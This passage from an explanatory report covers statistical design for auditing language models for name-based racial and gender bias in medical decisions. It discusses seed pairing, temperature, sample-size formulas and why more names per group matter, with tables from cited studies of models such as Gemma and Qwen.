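This test can still miss effects that go in opposite directions for different patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of 300 cases. The test detected the effect of a change of identity 94% of the time when the change raised the probability of an action by 10 points in every case, but only 5% of the time when it raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half. Auditors have to run each case many times under each name to find such effects.

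Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero doesn't always make its answers repeatable. It eliminated disagreement between repeated runs in three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but repeated runs of a commercial provider's model still disagreed in 2.3% of pairs. It also changes what the audit measures, because at temperature zero a model gives whichever answer is more probable. A name that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% therefore changes the result, but one that moves it from 60% to 90% has no visible effect. If the model will be used at a higher temperature, the audit should use that temperature too.

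### Pairing on the sampling seed

A better way to reduce noise is to use the same random seed for both names. A model uses a random number to pick each token from the probabilities it has calculated, and the seed fixes the sequence of these numbers.

As a simplified example, suppose a model prescribes an opioid when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its probability of prescribing, which is 60% for Emily and 65% for Lakisha. If the model draws a separate number for each patient, its answers differ in 0.60 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 47% of pairs, mostly by luck. If it uses the same number for both, they differ only when the number falls between 0.60 and 0.65, which happens 5% of the time. The average gap is 5 percentage points either way, but the difference within each pair has about a tenth of the variance when the number is shared, so the auditor needs about a tenth as many pairs to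 estimate the gap with the same precision.

In general:

variance of the difference = variance under name A + variance under name B − 2 × covariance

Using the same case for both names increases the covariance, because a severe case tends to get a strong painkiller under any name. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it makes comparisons more precise without extra samples. Sharing the seed can increase the covariance further. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) found that shared random draws reduced the number of samples needed to compare two models by up to 75%. They did not test names, but they expect the method to work best when the two sets of probabilities are similar, as they should be for one model given two nearly identical prompts.

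Young and Matthews paired their comparisons this way wherever they could. These are the shares of pairs in their first study in which the decision about a strong opioid changed, for prompts with names:

| Model | Same prompt, different seeds | Different identity, same seed | Different identity, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
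| Ministral 3 14B | 16.0% | 8.6% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 2.9% | 9.2% |

The first column is the noise floor, the rate at which answers change through random variation alone. The rates in the second column are all lower, but they can't be fairly compared with the floor because the shared seed removes noise only from the second column. Comparing the first and third columns is fair, and it shows that changing the identity made little difference. In the second study, it raised the rate of change above the floor by a median of 0.5 points. For a yes-or-no decision, shifting the probability of a yes by about 7 points in every case would be enough to produce that increase, so names may still affect individual cases in ways that cancel out on average.

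Sharing the seed had no clear benefit for GPT-4.1 mini or for any model with reasoning switched on. With reasoning on, this is probably because once two long chains of reasoning differ by a word, the same random numbers apply to different choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 could not be run with a seed through the provider in the study. Young and Matthews did not directly check that the same prompt and seed always gave the same answer.

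### How many answers an audit needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the size of a test that compares two models, which also works for two groups of names. For yes-or-no answers without pairing, it becomes:

answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ gap²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power). If about half the answers are yes, detecting a gap of 2 percentage points requires 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02², or about 9,800 answers per group. A 5-point gap requires about 1,570, and a 20-point gap about 100.

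The first study had 60 answers per identity in the prompts with names. Without pairing, and with half the answers yes, it could detect a gap of about 26 percentage points. Pairing lowered the detection limit for strong opioids to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the model. Similarly, if the two answers differ in only 10% of pairs, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 1,950 pairs, compared with 9,800 answers per group without pairing.

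These calculations treat every answer as independent, but answers about the same case tend to be alike. The detection limits therefore apply only to those six cases. When Young and Matthews treated each case as one observation, the intervals widened to the roughly 20 points mentioned above. Miller found that on one reading test, treating questions about the same passage as independent made the standard error about a third of its proper size.

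### Why more answers cannot replace more names

Names cause the same problem as cases. If an auditor wants to know about a group and not just about two people called Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, the names are a sample too. With *k* names per group and *n* answers per name:

variance of the group's mean = between-name variance ÷ *k* + response variance ÷ (*k* × *n*)

Between-name variance is how much the true averages for individual names differ within a group, and response variance is how much the answers for a single name vary. More answers per name shrink only the second term. In an invented example, the opioid rates for names within a group have a standard deviation of 3 points, and about half of all answers are yes:

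| Names per group | Answers per name | Answers per group | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 27 points |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 points |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 8.4 points |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 2.7 points |

An audit with two names could not reliably detect a gap of less than 8.4 points, however many answers it collected. Spreading 10,000 answers over 40 names lowers the limit to 2.7 points.

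The first study used two names for each identity and collected 30 answers per name from each model. Gemma gave Greg Baker an average pain rating of 7.67, the lowest of all 16 names, and gave the other White man, Todd Walsh, 7.77. The other seven identities averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the study, the audit might have reported that Gemma rates everyone else's pain higher than a White man's.

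The formula shows that two names per identity give only an imprecise estimate. Gemma's ratings for two names with the same identity differed by up to 0.10 points. Pooling these differences over all eight identities gives a standard error of about 0.05 points for the gap between two identities, including both between-name and response variance. The largest gap in the ratings, 0.12 points in favour of Hispanic women, is about two and a half times that. It is also the largest of 28 gaps across the four models, so it could well be due to chance or to the choice of names. A gap that small would hardly matter to a patient, but the same uncertainty affects the opioid decisions, where the differences could be much larger.

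In the first study, the two Black men and the two Black women share the surnames Washington and Jefferson, and the four White patients share Baker and Walsh. The effect of a surname could therefore look like an effect of race, as in the study by Salinas and colleagues.

Using ten names per identity in the Q-Pain cases is an improvement, but each name appeared in only five of the 50 cases, so an unusual result could come from the name, the case or the combination of the two. Cost was not the obstacle to using more names, since the commercial providers charged $14.68 in total for the answers in the study.
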